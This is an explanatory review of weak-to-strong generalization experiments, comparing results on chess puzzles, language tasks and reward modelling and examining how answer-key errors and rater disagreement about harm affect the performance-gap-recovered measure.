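# Whether weak-to-strong results from games and puzzles carry over to alignment tasks

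## What a weak-to-strong experiment on a game measures

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable AI model trained on a less capable model's answers becomes better at the task than the model that supplied them. This interests AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may one day be less capable than the models they supervise. Many of the experiments use tasks with known answers, such as chess puzzles, but alignment requires supervision on questions with less clear answers, such as whether a model is being honest or whether its actions hurt somebody. Whether the puzzle results carry over to those questions depends first on what the experiments measure.

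### A weak model in the place of people

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the kind of output they rated highly. Developers usually also train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its predictions as the rating. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

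*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant, more capable than any person, that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its human supervisors cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They can still give ratings, but some will be wrong and nobody will know which.

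That case is hard to study directly, because people who cannot judge the code also cannot judge whether their supervision worked. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman assistant. People can check both models' work on the chosen tasks, so the researchers can know the correct answers and measure how well the supervision worked. The procedure also needs no human labellers, which makes it quick to repeat with other models and tasks.

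OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short summary for a general audience, presents the setup as an analogy for a problem that researchers could not yet study directly. Jan Leike, who worked on the project, said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that people differ from small models, so the experiment supports reasoning by analogy but proves nothing about human supervisors.

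It is not obvious that the large model should ever beat the small model that supervises it, since training pushes it to reproduce the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. But the large model may have already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. If so, the small model's answers only have to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues call this eliciting what the model already knows, as opposed to teaching it something new.

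### The three training runs

In the chess version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues used puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from it. The model receives the moves so far in chess notation and has to write only the first move of the solution.

In the first run, the researchers make the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model, which means training it a little further, on 50,000 puzzles labeled with the correct moves. They then run it on another 50,000 puzzles and record the move it gives the highest probability in each. These moves are the weak labels. Many are right and many are wrong, with no indication of which are which.

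In the second run, researchers fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those other puzzles, using the weak labels instead of the correct moves. If the student then solves more puzzles than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalization has occurred.

In the third run, the researchers fine-tune the large model on correct moves for comparison, and its score is the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues treat this ceiling as a stand-in for the large model's full ability at the task. The researchers then test all the models on 5,000 new puzzles and score each model by the share of puzzles for which it writes the correct move.

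The team repeated this for many pairs of small and large models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. It tested them on chess, 22 language-classification datasets, and the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The results differed a good deal across these three settings.

The procedure uses correct answers to train the supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to mark the test. Only the student trains without them. Burns and colleagues say that such answers would be missing for a task that only a superhuman model could do, and that they use them for scientific purposes. This design therefore needs a task whose correct answers are already known, which is a large part of the appeal of games.

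### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of the three scores is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

In an invented example, the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, the student 50% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 40 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 10/40, or 0.25. A student that only matched its supervisor would get 0, and one that reached the ceiling would get 1. PGR is below 0 when the student does worse than its supervisor and above 1 when it does better than the ceiling model.

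PGR is a ratio, so it does not measure how good the student is. If the ceiling in the example fell from 80% to 60%, PGR would double to 0.5, although the student would still solve half of the puzzles.

PGR also measures improvement from the supervisor's score and ignores how well the student would have done without fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead measure from the student's score before fine-tuning and call the result "recovery". The two measures can differ widely. In one of their tests, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the small model scored 43.1% and the large one 73.8% before any fine-tuning. Plain training on the small model's labels brought the large model to 74.7%, and training on correct labels brought it to 81.2%. Recovery is about 12%, because the weak labels added only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points. PGR, calculated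 from the same figures, is 0.83.

Both numbers are valid, but PGR measures how far the student ended up above its supervisor, while recovery measures what the weak labels contributed. On chess puzzles in the same study, the untrained models scored 0.0%, so recovery is the student's score as a share of the ceiling. This is higher than PGR whenever the supervisor scores above zero and the student scores between the supervisor and the ceiling. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which measure the researchers used.

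### What a game supplies

Chess and Sudoku are rule-closed domains, which are tasks whose rules are fixed and complete, so that every answer is right or wrong by those rules. A Sudoku solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Anyone can check a finished grid without knowing how the solver arrived at it. Leike (2023) makes the same point about chess in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The system may play any legal move, and the evaluator can look at who won without needing to understand the strategy.

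Experimenters rarely work out the answers by hand. They rely on an oracle, a source whose answers they treat as correct. For Sudoku, the oracle is a constraint solver, a program that searches the permitted ways of filling the grid and can prove that only one works. For chess, it is usually an engine. Modern engines beat every human player, but in most positions the engine's preferred move is an excellent estimate rather than a proven best move, so the oracle may sometimes be wrong.

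Smaller games allow comparison with an exact oracle, which can reveal mistakes that ordinary play would miss. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing against themselves, on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a bar with one poisoned square. The programs played both games strongly, but comparison with the oracle showed that they still strayed from perfect play.

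Four properties of such games matter for weak-to-strong experiments. Correctness is exact, because a move either matches the answer key or does not, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues mark their chess puzzles this way. Information is complete, since everything that bears on the answer is on the board or in the record of moves. The rules are fixed, so they are the same in the training set, the test set and any later game. There is also no dispute over values, since players who prefer different styles still agree that checkmate wins.

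The targets of alignment supervision are less obliging:

- Honesty, in the sense that Burns and colleagues adopt, means that a model reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true, so a list of true statements cannot serve as the answer key.
- Harm can fall outside anything the supervisor gets to see, people disagree about what counts as harm, and letting an action run its course to find out may itself be unsafe, a difficulty that *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises for alignment tasks in general.
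- The quality of research may become clear only decades later, as with the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which physicists widely accepted in the 19th century and gave up after an experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The aether example comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which follows Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

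All rule-closed tasks are crisp, but many crisp tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, are not rule-closed. The code has to run on real machines and real data, whose behaviour no set of rules fully describes.

Leike's 2024 talk gives examples of fuzzy tasks in the form of yes-or-no questions: whether a statement is true, which of two responses is less offensive, and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He assumes that each question has a true answer, but the supervisor usually can't access it and has to rely on substitutes. He puts the question of what counts as good alignment research in the same category.

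People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they recognise pictures of buses very well, even though they cannot write down exact criteria for what counts as one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If raters erred at random, a developer could hire more of them and let the errors cancel, but hiring more raters does not remove an error that nearly all of them share. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such tasks, including deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour once it is in use.

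By contrast, methods for improving weak-to-strong training are easy to score, because each one yields a PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call the problem "outcome-gradable" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, adds that most alignment problems are far less neat. In the study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for methods that raise PGR, which was possible because they had a single objective score to work with.

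### Two meanings of "carry over"

When someone asks whether a result from a game carries over to alignment, the question can concern a method or a model.

To transfer a method, researchers find a training recipe that raises PGR on chess puzzles and then apply it to a different task. A new weak supervisor labels examples of that task and a new student learns from those labels, with neither model having trained on chess. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test that started from chat-preference data instead of a game. Their AI researchers found two recipes on that data, which the team then tried on mathematics and coding. One recipe worked on both tasks and the other only on mathematics. Such a test also needs correct answers for the new task, because PGR can't be computed without them.

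Developers train a model on tasks they can check and hope it then does better at a task they cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a training proxy and the other one the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations. With this approach, nobody has to label the true task, but because nobody can evaluate that task, nobody can directly measure whether the model has improved at it.

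A weak-to-strong method might work on every task anyone tries, even if a model trained with it on chess gains nothing outside chess. The reverse could also happen. The standard experiment tests only the method. Its student is trained and tested on chess puzzles, so its PGR doesn't show how the same model would do if asked to assess a research paper.

Results from games can be read in three ways. They may be over-optimistic, if a method recovers a smaller share of the gap where answers are disputed or hidden than it does on puzzles. They may be uninformative, if a chess puzzle and a question about honesty differ in too many ways for a score on one to predict a score on the other. Or they may be a lower bound, if games are in some respects harder for a language model, in which case a method that succeeds on them should do at least as well on tasks closer to what the model has read about.

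## The same experiment on chess, language tasks and reward modelling

Running the same experiment on both a game and a task from real alignment work would make it easier to choose between those readings. Only one published study appears to have done so. Burns and colleagues did the same three training runs on chess puzzles, 22 language datasets and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Their models date from 2023 and much stronger ones exist now, so the figures are a historical baseline.

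### The three settings

The models in all three settings share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size. The results here come from plain fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the supervisor's labels with no other help.

The language datasets cover subjects including sentiment, commonsense reasoning, inference and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into two-way choices. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judges whether that answer is correct. The researchers also kept the two classes about equal in size, so a model that guesses scores about 50%.

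In chess, the model writes a move, and only the move in the answer key counts.

In reward modelling, each item is a conversation ending with a user message, followed by two possible replies. A human labeller has marked one reply as better. The model scores each reply separately, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The test measures how often the model agrees with the labeller. Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant with these reward models, so the results concern only how well the models predict preferences.

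### Results of plain fine-tuning

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but by very different margins.

On the language tasks, the median student recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when its supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. The share recovered rose with the size of both supervisor and student. The rise with student size is encouraging for anyone who expects the gap between people and models to widen.

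In chess, by contrast, for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and bigger students trained on the same poor labels solved hardly any more puzzles than smaller ones. PGR was higher with larger supervisors, and could exceed 40% when the student was only a little bigger than its supervisor.

The chess models could already solve some puzzles before fine-tuning, but students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer afterwards. PGR does not measure this loss, so a student with a positive PGR can still be worse at chess puzzles than it was before training.

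Reward modelling gave the poorest results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size.

Students generalized much less well on chess than on the language tasks, and with the smallest supervisors they did no better on chess than on reward modelling. Chess has the most exact answers of the three, so exact answers are not enough to produce good generalization. This makes sense because the student never trains on those answers. It trains on a set of moves that includes wrong ones, and those moves are no better for the researchers knowing the correct ones.

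The result for reward modelling is more worrying because this setting is the closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Their experiment can't support the further conclusion that preference tasks generalize badly because they are fuzzy, and they list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

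### What else differed besides the task

Burns and colleagues used the same overall design in all three settings but adapted the training to each one:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A choice between two labels | A written move | A score for each of two replies |
| Score from guessing | 50% | Close to zero | About 50% |
| Weak labels | Soft (probabilities) | Hard (one move) | Soft (probabilities) |
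| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, judged by the weak labels | No | No |
| Examples per training step | 32 | 32 | 220 |

Some of these choices probably hurt the chess results. A soft label might give 55% to one answer and 45% to the other, which shows how unsure the supervisor was. A chess label contains only the supervisor's top move, so it looks the same whether the supervisor saw an obvious checkmate or was nearly undecided between two moves. The student therefore can't give doubtful labels less weight.

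The length of training matters too. Burns and colleagues point out that a student trained on unlimited data simply to match the weak labels should end up copying its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. They saw early signs of this on both the language tasks and reward modelling, where students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes before they had gone through the training data once. The chess students went through their training data five times without early stopping, which halts training when a check on held-out examples suggests it has gone far enough. They may have had more opportunity to absorb the supervisor's mistakes, although how much this hurt their performance is unknown.

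The effect of early stopping in the other two settings can be roughly estimated from a test in which the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best moment to stop. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels. The early stopping they actually used on those tasks therefore added about 5 points. In reward modelling, stopping according to the correct answers added about 5 points. Neither figure comes close to explaining why PGR was 10% in one setting and more than 50% in the other.

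When the researchers combined cheating early stopping with generative fine-tuning, an extra round of training on the text of the replies, PGR in reward modelling rose further, to 30–40%, which they describe as competitive with the other two settings. The ranking of the three tasks therefore depends partly on the training method, and a method that suits one task may hurt performance on another.

The effect of the output format is harder to guess. A two-way question has only one wrong answer, but a chess position can have dozens, some nearly as good as the right move and others disastrous. That could make the supervisor's errors harder to copy, or it could make its labels less useful as a hint about what the task is. A cleaner experiment would keep the format, label type and training length fixed and change only the content. For instance, a model could choose the better of two chess moves in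 one run and the better of two replies in another, with soft labels and a single pass through the data in both.

In principle, one part of the study already allows such a comparison. Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements labelled by people, and they went through the same procedure as the datasets on science or sentiment. One covers whether an excuse for not doing something is valid, another whether a statement about fairness is reasonable, and the other two draw on ideas of virtue and utility. If PGR were far lower on these than on the science questions, that would be evidence that moral content makes weak supervision less effective.

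Readers can't check this, however, because the plots identify the datasets only by number, in a random order. Burns and colleagues give confidentiality as the reason. A side experiment that tested prompting instead of fine-tuning used seven datasets, three of them from ETHICS, but Burns and colleagues report only the average over all seven.

### Later experiments on games and other checkable tasks

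No later study appears to have tested a game and a preference, honesty or safety task under the same protocol. Several experiments have tested one kind of task or the other, and they show how much a comparison between tasks can change with the models and the measure used.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues come closest to replicating the game experiment. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families on chess puzzles, multiple-choice knowledge questions and competition mathematics. They mainly studied a method for filtering out bad labels, but they also report results for students trained on an unfiltered selection, which is close to plain fine-tuning. The table gives their accuracies in percent and the PGR calculated from them.

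| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Student after training | Strong ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 12.2% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 0.38 | 70.3% |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 | 86.8% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 | 95.5% |
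| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 0.94 | 83.5% |

With the OLMo2 models, chess looks much harder than knowledge questions when measured by PGR and much easier when measured by recovery, because the student starts from a different level on each task. On the knowledge questions, the 13B model's score before any training already amounts to a PGR of 0.81, and training on the weak labels raised it only to 0.83. On chess it started from zero, so all of its later ability came from training.

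The supervisors also differed across domains. On the knowledge questions, the supervisor's score is identical to that of the small model before fine-tuning, which indicates that the researchers used that model unchanged. The untrained models score zero on chess, so the researchers must have fine-tuned the chess supervisor first, as Burns and colleagues did for all of their tasks. The students were trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics and by fine-tuning on the labels in the other two domains.

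With the Qwen3 models, the difference between chess and knowledge nearly disappears on either measure. PGR on chess also doesn't fall steadily as the student grows. It is 0.94 for the 1.7B student, 0.68 for the 4B, 0.89 for the 8B and 0.95 for the 14B. This does not contradict the earlier chess results, since the largest student here has only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also got their best chess results at small gaps between student and supervisor, and PGR collapsed only at gaps of many orders of magnitude. Nobody seems to have repeated the chess experiment at those larger gaps.

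Changing the models can matter as much as changing the task. Reinforcement learning can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores even when the rewards carry little or no information about which answers are right. To check whether this explained their results, Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran another mathematics test with a Gemma 3 supervisor and a Llama 3.1 student. Plain training on the weak labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, just below its supervisor's 43.5%. Training on correct answers would have raised it to 51.7%. The PGR is about −0.07, against 0.94 for the Qwen3 pair in the table. The two tests also used different problem sets, though both consisted of mathematics problems with exact answers.

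*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contains a similar warning. With GPT-2 as the supervisor and plain fine-tuning, average PGR was 29.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, 16.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 student and 3.3% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. This spread is comparable to the differences between settings in the 2023 study.

Interactive tasks in a simulated world resemble games in that the program running them can score the outcome. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) covers three of them, including ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation in which a model carries out school science experiments. Strong models trained on the weak model's attempts consistently beat the weak model, though the margin was modest, at most 4.3% with one of the standard methods. Like the chess results, this shows that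 weak supervision can work where a program scores the outcome, but it doesn't show how the same models would do on a question of honesty or harm.

### Later experiments on preferences

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion. Each supervisor learned from the datasets' own preference labels on half of the training data, then labelled the other half for its student. The researchers tested each student on the dataset it had trained on and on the other two in the same category.

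Students trained with existing weak-to-strong methods often matched or approached the strong ceiling when tested on the dataset they were trained on. The absolute gains were small, however, so the improvement over 2023, when 10% of the gap was recovered, is less impressive than it looks. A Qwen3 student given plain training on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset and by 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

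PGR became almost meaningless here. One student trained on a harmlessness dataset, using a method that encourages confident predictions, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on that dataset and transferred negatively to another. A different method produced a PGR of −1,315.4%. Such values arise when the small model is nearly as good as the large one after both train on the datasets' own labels. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling model 70.1% and the student 71.5%, the student has gained 1.5 points on a gap of 0.1, so its PGR is 1,500%. In the chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 26 to 33 points for the largest students, which makes PGR fairly stable. A rounding error can double a preference PGR, so it is hard to compare with a chess PGR.

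The figures from Le and colleagues also make it risky to quote the 2023 comparison's "about 10%" as a fixed property of preference tasks. They do not show that the original reward-modelling result was wrong, because their study used different data and a much narrower range of model sizes.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) has a different problem with the ceiling, which came out below the weak-to-strong result in one experiment. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters was trained on human preferences between answers on online forums about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. It then supervised students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a separate preference model compared each student with a baseline. Students aligned by an existing method scored 55.8% on average with the weak model's labels and 53.9% with the human labels,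 which should have set the ceiling. One possible reason is that the judge model had biases of its own, which is hard to rule out on tasks where no solver or engine can check the answers.

Wen and colleagues used AI researchers to search for better training methods, and covered both preferences and checkable tasks. The checkable tasks were mathematics and coding, not games.

### An apparent replication

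*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports results on language tasks, chess and ChatGPT reward modelling that closely follow those of Burns and colleagues (2023). On language tasks, PGR often exceeds 50% for the largest students. On chess it falls as students get larger, and on reward modelling it rarely exceeds 20%.

There are good reasons not to count this as independent evidence. The paper's description of its experiments lists only the language tasks and chess, but its results also include reward modelling. The reward-modelling data for ChatGPT is proprietary to OpenAI, and the paper does not explain how researchers outside the company obtained it. The paper also describes accessing GPT-4-family models, spanning seven orders of magnitude of computation, through OpenAI's public interface and replacing the final layer of each. That interface does not give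 users access to a model's layers, and the models in the original study were an internal series that did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Unless the paper's researchers explain where the data and models came from, it is safest to treat the reward-modelling figures as a restatement of the 2023 results.

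## Exact answers and disputed answers

The chess puzzles and the preference data in the 2023 experiment also differ in where their correct answers come from. A puzzle has a best move, but the "correct" reply in reward modelling is the one a labeller preferred, and another labeller might have chosen differently. The experiment treats both as the truth, so a low PGR in reward modelling could be caused by unreliable labels or by a poor student model.

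### Where the answer key enters

The supervisor and the ceiling model are trained on the answer key, and every test is scored against it, so all three scores in the PGR formula depend on it. Changing the key can change PGR even if every model's answers stay the same.

The effect is easiest to see when the three models stay fixed and only the answer key changes. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, the supervisor is truly right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student closes 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 2/3.

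### Random errors

Now suppose that people wrote the key and sometimes slipped. Each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the question and whatever the models answered. With only two possible answers, a model agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong. A model with true accuracy a therefore has an expected score of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If e is 0.2, the supervisor's 60% becomes 56%, the student's 80% becomes 68% and the ceiling model's 90% becomes 74%. PGR is (68 − 56) / (74 − 56), or 12/18, which is still 2/3. The added e cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the factor 1 − 2e cancels in the division.

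The noise makes PGR harder to measure because it shrinks the gap between supervisor and ceiling from 30 points to 18, while the random variation from the choice of test questions stays about the same. Researchers would need nearly three times as many questions (1/0.6², or 2.8) for the same precision. They could also have several people label each question. If five labellers each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time.

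A chess engine that occasionally picks the wrong move has much the same effect. A model that misses the right move will rarely choose the same wrong move as the engine, so each score is roughly a(1 − e). If the engine is wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), the three scores become 48, 64 and 72, and PGR is again 2/3.

Asking people the same question twice gives an estimate of how often they make mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If each judgement were independently wrong with probability e, two judgements would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which would make e about 0.15 for strong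 preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. These estimates are rough because the sample is small and the scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

Errors in a real answer key are therefore not spread evenly, and this can change PGR. Suppose the student gets right everything the supervisor does plus 20 clear cases, and the ceiling model gets all of those right plus 10 close calls. With the two error rates above, the student's measured gain over the supervisor shrinks from 20 points to about 13.8, and the ceiling model's further gain shrinks from 10 points to about 4.1. PGR rises from 0.67 to 0.77 because the key is least reliable on the close calls, which the student still gets wrong.

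Careless errors in the test labels are a poor explanation for the low performance gap recovered (PGR) that Burns and colleagues found in reward modelling. Errors spread evenly across the test set leave PGR unchanged, and errors concentrated on close comparisons would more likely raise it. This reasoning doesn't cover errors in the training labels.

### Errors that the key shares with a model

The result is very different when the key has the same mistakes as one of the models. If the same three models answer 100 two-way questions, and on 10 of them the key contains the supervisor's wrong answer while the student and the ceiling model answer correctly, the supervisor gains 10 points and the other two each lose 10.

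| Key used to mark the test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 56 | 68 | 74 | 0.67 |
| Contains 10 of the supervisor's mistakes | 70 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Contains 5 mistakes that only the student makes | 55 | 85 | 85 | 1 |

In the third row, the key is right on 90 of the 100 questions, more than the randomly flipped key, but the student shows no improvement. In the last row, the student instead seems to have reached the ceiling, because the key contains some of the student's mistakes.

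The ceiling model also trains on answers from the same source, so it may learn the mistakes too. If it copies the supervisor's answer on those 10 questions, it gets only 80 right, the same as the student, and PGR against the correct answers is 1. Under the biased key, the supervisor and the student each score 70 and the ceiling model scores 90, so PGR is 0. The student would appear to have learned nothing beyond its supervisor, even though it got as many questions right as the ceiling model.

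The supervisor in reward modelling could easily share mistakes with the answer key. Burns and colleagues trained it on half of the preference comparisons. If most labellers favoured longer replies, for example, the supervisor could learn to do the same, and the test would count that preference as correct. A student that judged replies better than the labellers would score lower for it. Nobody appears to have measured how much this contributes to the low PGR in reward modelling.

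There is evidence that different groups of labellers produce different keys. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI replies, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' label still differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because such pairs are probably easier to judge. That figure is close to the 10 questions in the worked example, although all 10 of those fell in the most damaging place.

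Averaging removes some of this. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' labels and then by the crowd's, and got the same order both times. But switching groups changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and Jha estimates that a ranking of 20 models would almost certainly change. PGR is more sensitive to such shifts than a ranking because it divides one difference between scores by another. Win rate and accuracy are different measures, but a shift of similar size in accuracy could erase the small gains in the preference experiments by Le and colleagues.

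Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of the same pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha suggests, but has not tested, that such models agree more with the crowd because much of their preference training data comes from paid crowd workers. If so, an answer key made by the crowd would favour models that had already learned the crowd's preferences.

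### Puzzles with several right answers

An exact task can still have more than one right answer. For *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) wrote 270 puzzles, each with three to eight valid answers. In some, the solver had to find one legal placement in a Sudoku grid. In others, the solver had to find a shortest path through a maze or a way of making 24 from four numbers. They gave the puzzles to 521 people, and gave each puzzle a hundred times to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

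People and models solved the puzzles reliably but chose different solutions. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of correct answers on a scale from 0, where a solver always gives the same answer, to 1, where it gives each valid answer equally often. On the 100 main puzzles, people averaged 0.82, Claude 0.48, Gemini 0.45 and GPT 0.29. On Sudoku, people scored 0.91 and GPT 0.02, so GPT nearly always made the same placement. The models' choices were generally closer to each other's than to people's.

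This matters when an answer key lists only one of the valid answers. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model again give valid answers to 60%, 80% and 90% of puzzles, but the supervisor wasn't trained on the key. When the supervisor and student solve a puzzle, they give the listed answer only half the time, so they score 30% and 40%. The ceiling model learned from the key and gives the listed answer whenever it solves a puzzle, so it scores 90%. PGR falls from 0.67 to 10/60, or 0.17, although every model solves as many puzzles as before.

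This is easy to fix for a rule-closed task, because a program can accept any answer that obeys the rules instead of comparing answers with a list. A chess experiment that accepts only the listed move has the same problem wherever another move is just as good, but an engine could find those positions. In these tasks, the rules determine which differences between answers don't matter, but no such rules exist for judging harm.

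### Disagreement about harm

Recent safety datasets differ widely in how much people agree about harm. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters of the models' outputs agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even so, they often disagreed about how severe one model's worst outputs were.

Labellers can also agree closely overall but disagree on many of the cases that matter. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs. Their agreement was 0.87 on a similar scale. But one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103, so the two disagreed on at least 58 of the 161. That is about 6% of the whole set and 36% of the pairs the first person marked as harmful.

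A weak-to-strong experiment would raise the share of disputed answers. If it balanced the two classes, as Burns and colleagues did with their language datasets, it would keep the 161 harmful pairs and 161 of the harmless ones, and at least 18% of the resulting questions would have disputed answers.

Labels also depend on what is being judged. In the same study, labels for the prompt alone matched the AI judge's labels for the whole exchange only 62.76% of the time, and most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe responses. A researcher who tested a model trained on one kind of label against the other would count many answers as errors only because the model was trained on a different question.

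Agreement drops when researchers pick borderline cases on purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate the harm of prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Cohen's kappa, another measure that sets chance agreement at 0, was 0.55 when the ratings were reduced to harmful or not harmful. A classifier trained on the combined human labels scored 0.811 on F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Training on the dataset's original labels gave 0.800. The gain is small, but it shows that people's combined judgement can still be useful when they moderately disagree with each other.

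In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, and people disagreed most about those of middling to fairly high harm. One prompt that divided them asked which objects appear most often in the academic literature on self-harm. With 100 raters the average rating is stable, so random mistakes by individual raters are no longer the main concern.

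Raters' backgrounds still matter, though perhaps less than one might expect. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Together, the traits Li and colleagues measured explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting interactions between traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. A different mix of raters would therefore change the answer key somewhat, but most disagreement between individuals comes from something else.

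Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than the public does. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, each from 1 to 5. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from the raters and from measurement error. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD.

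The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply about whether a response was clear enough about the limits of an AI. One gave a high rating only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and rated 92% of the responses 2. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that this psychiatrist rated 4, the stricter one rated 163 at 2, and averaging those two ratings gives 3, which neither gave.

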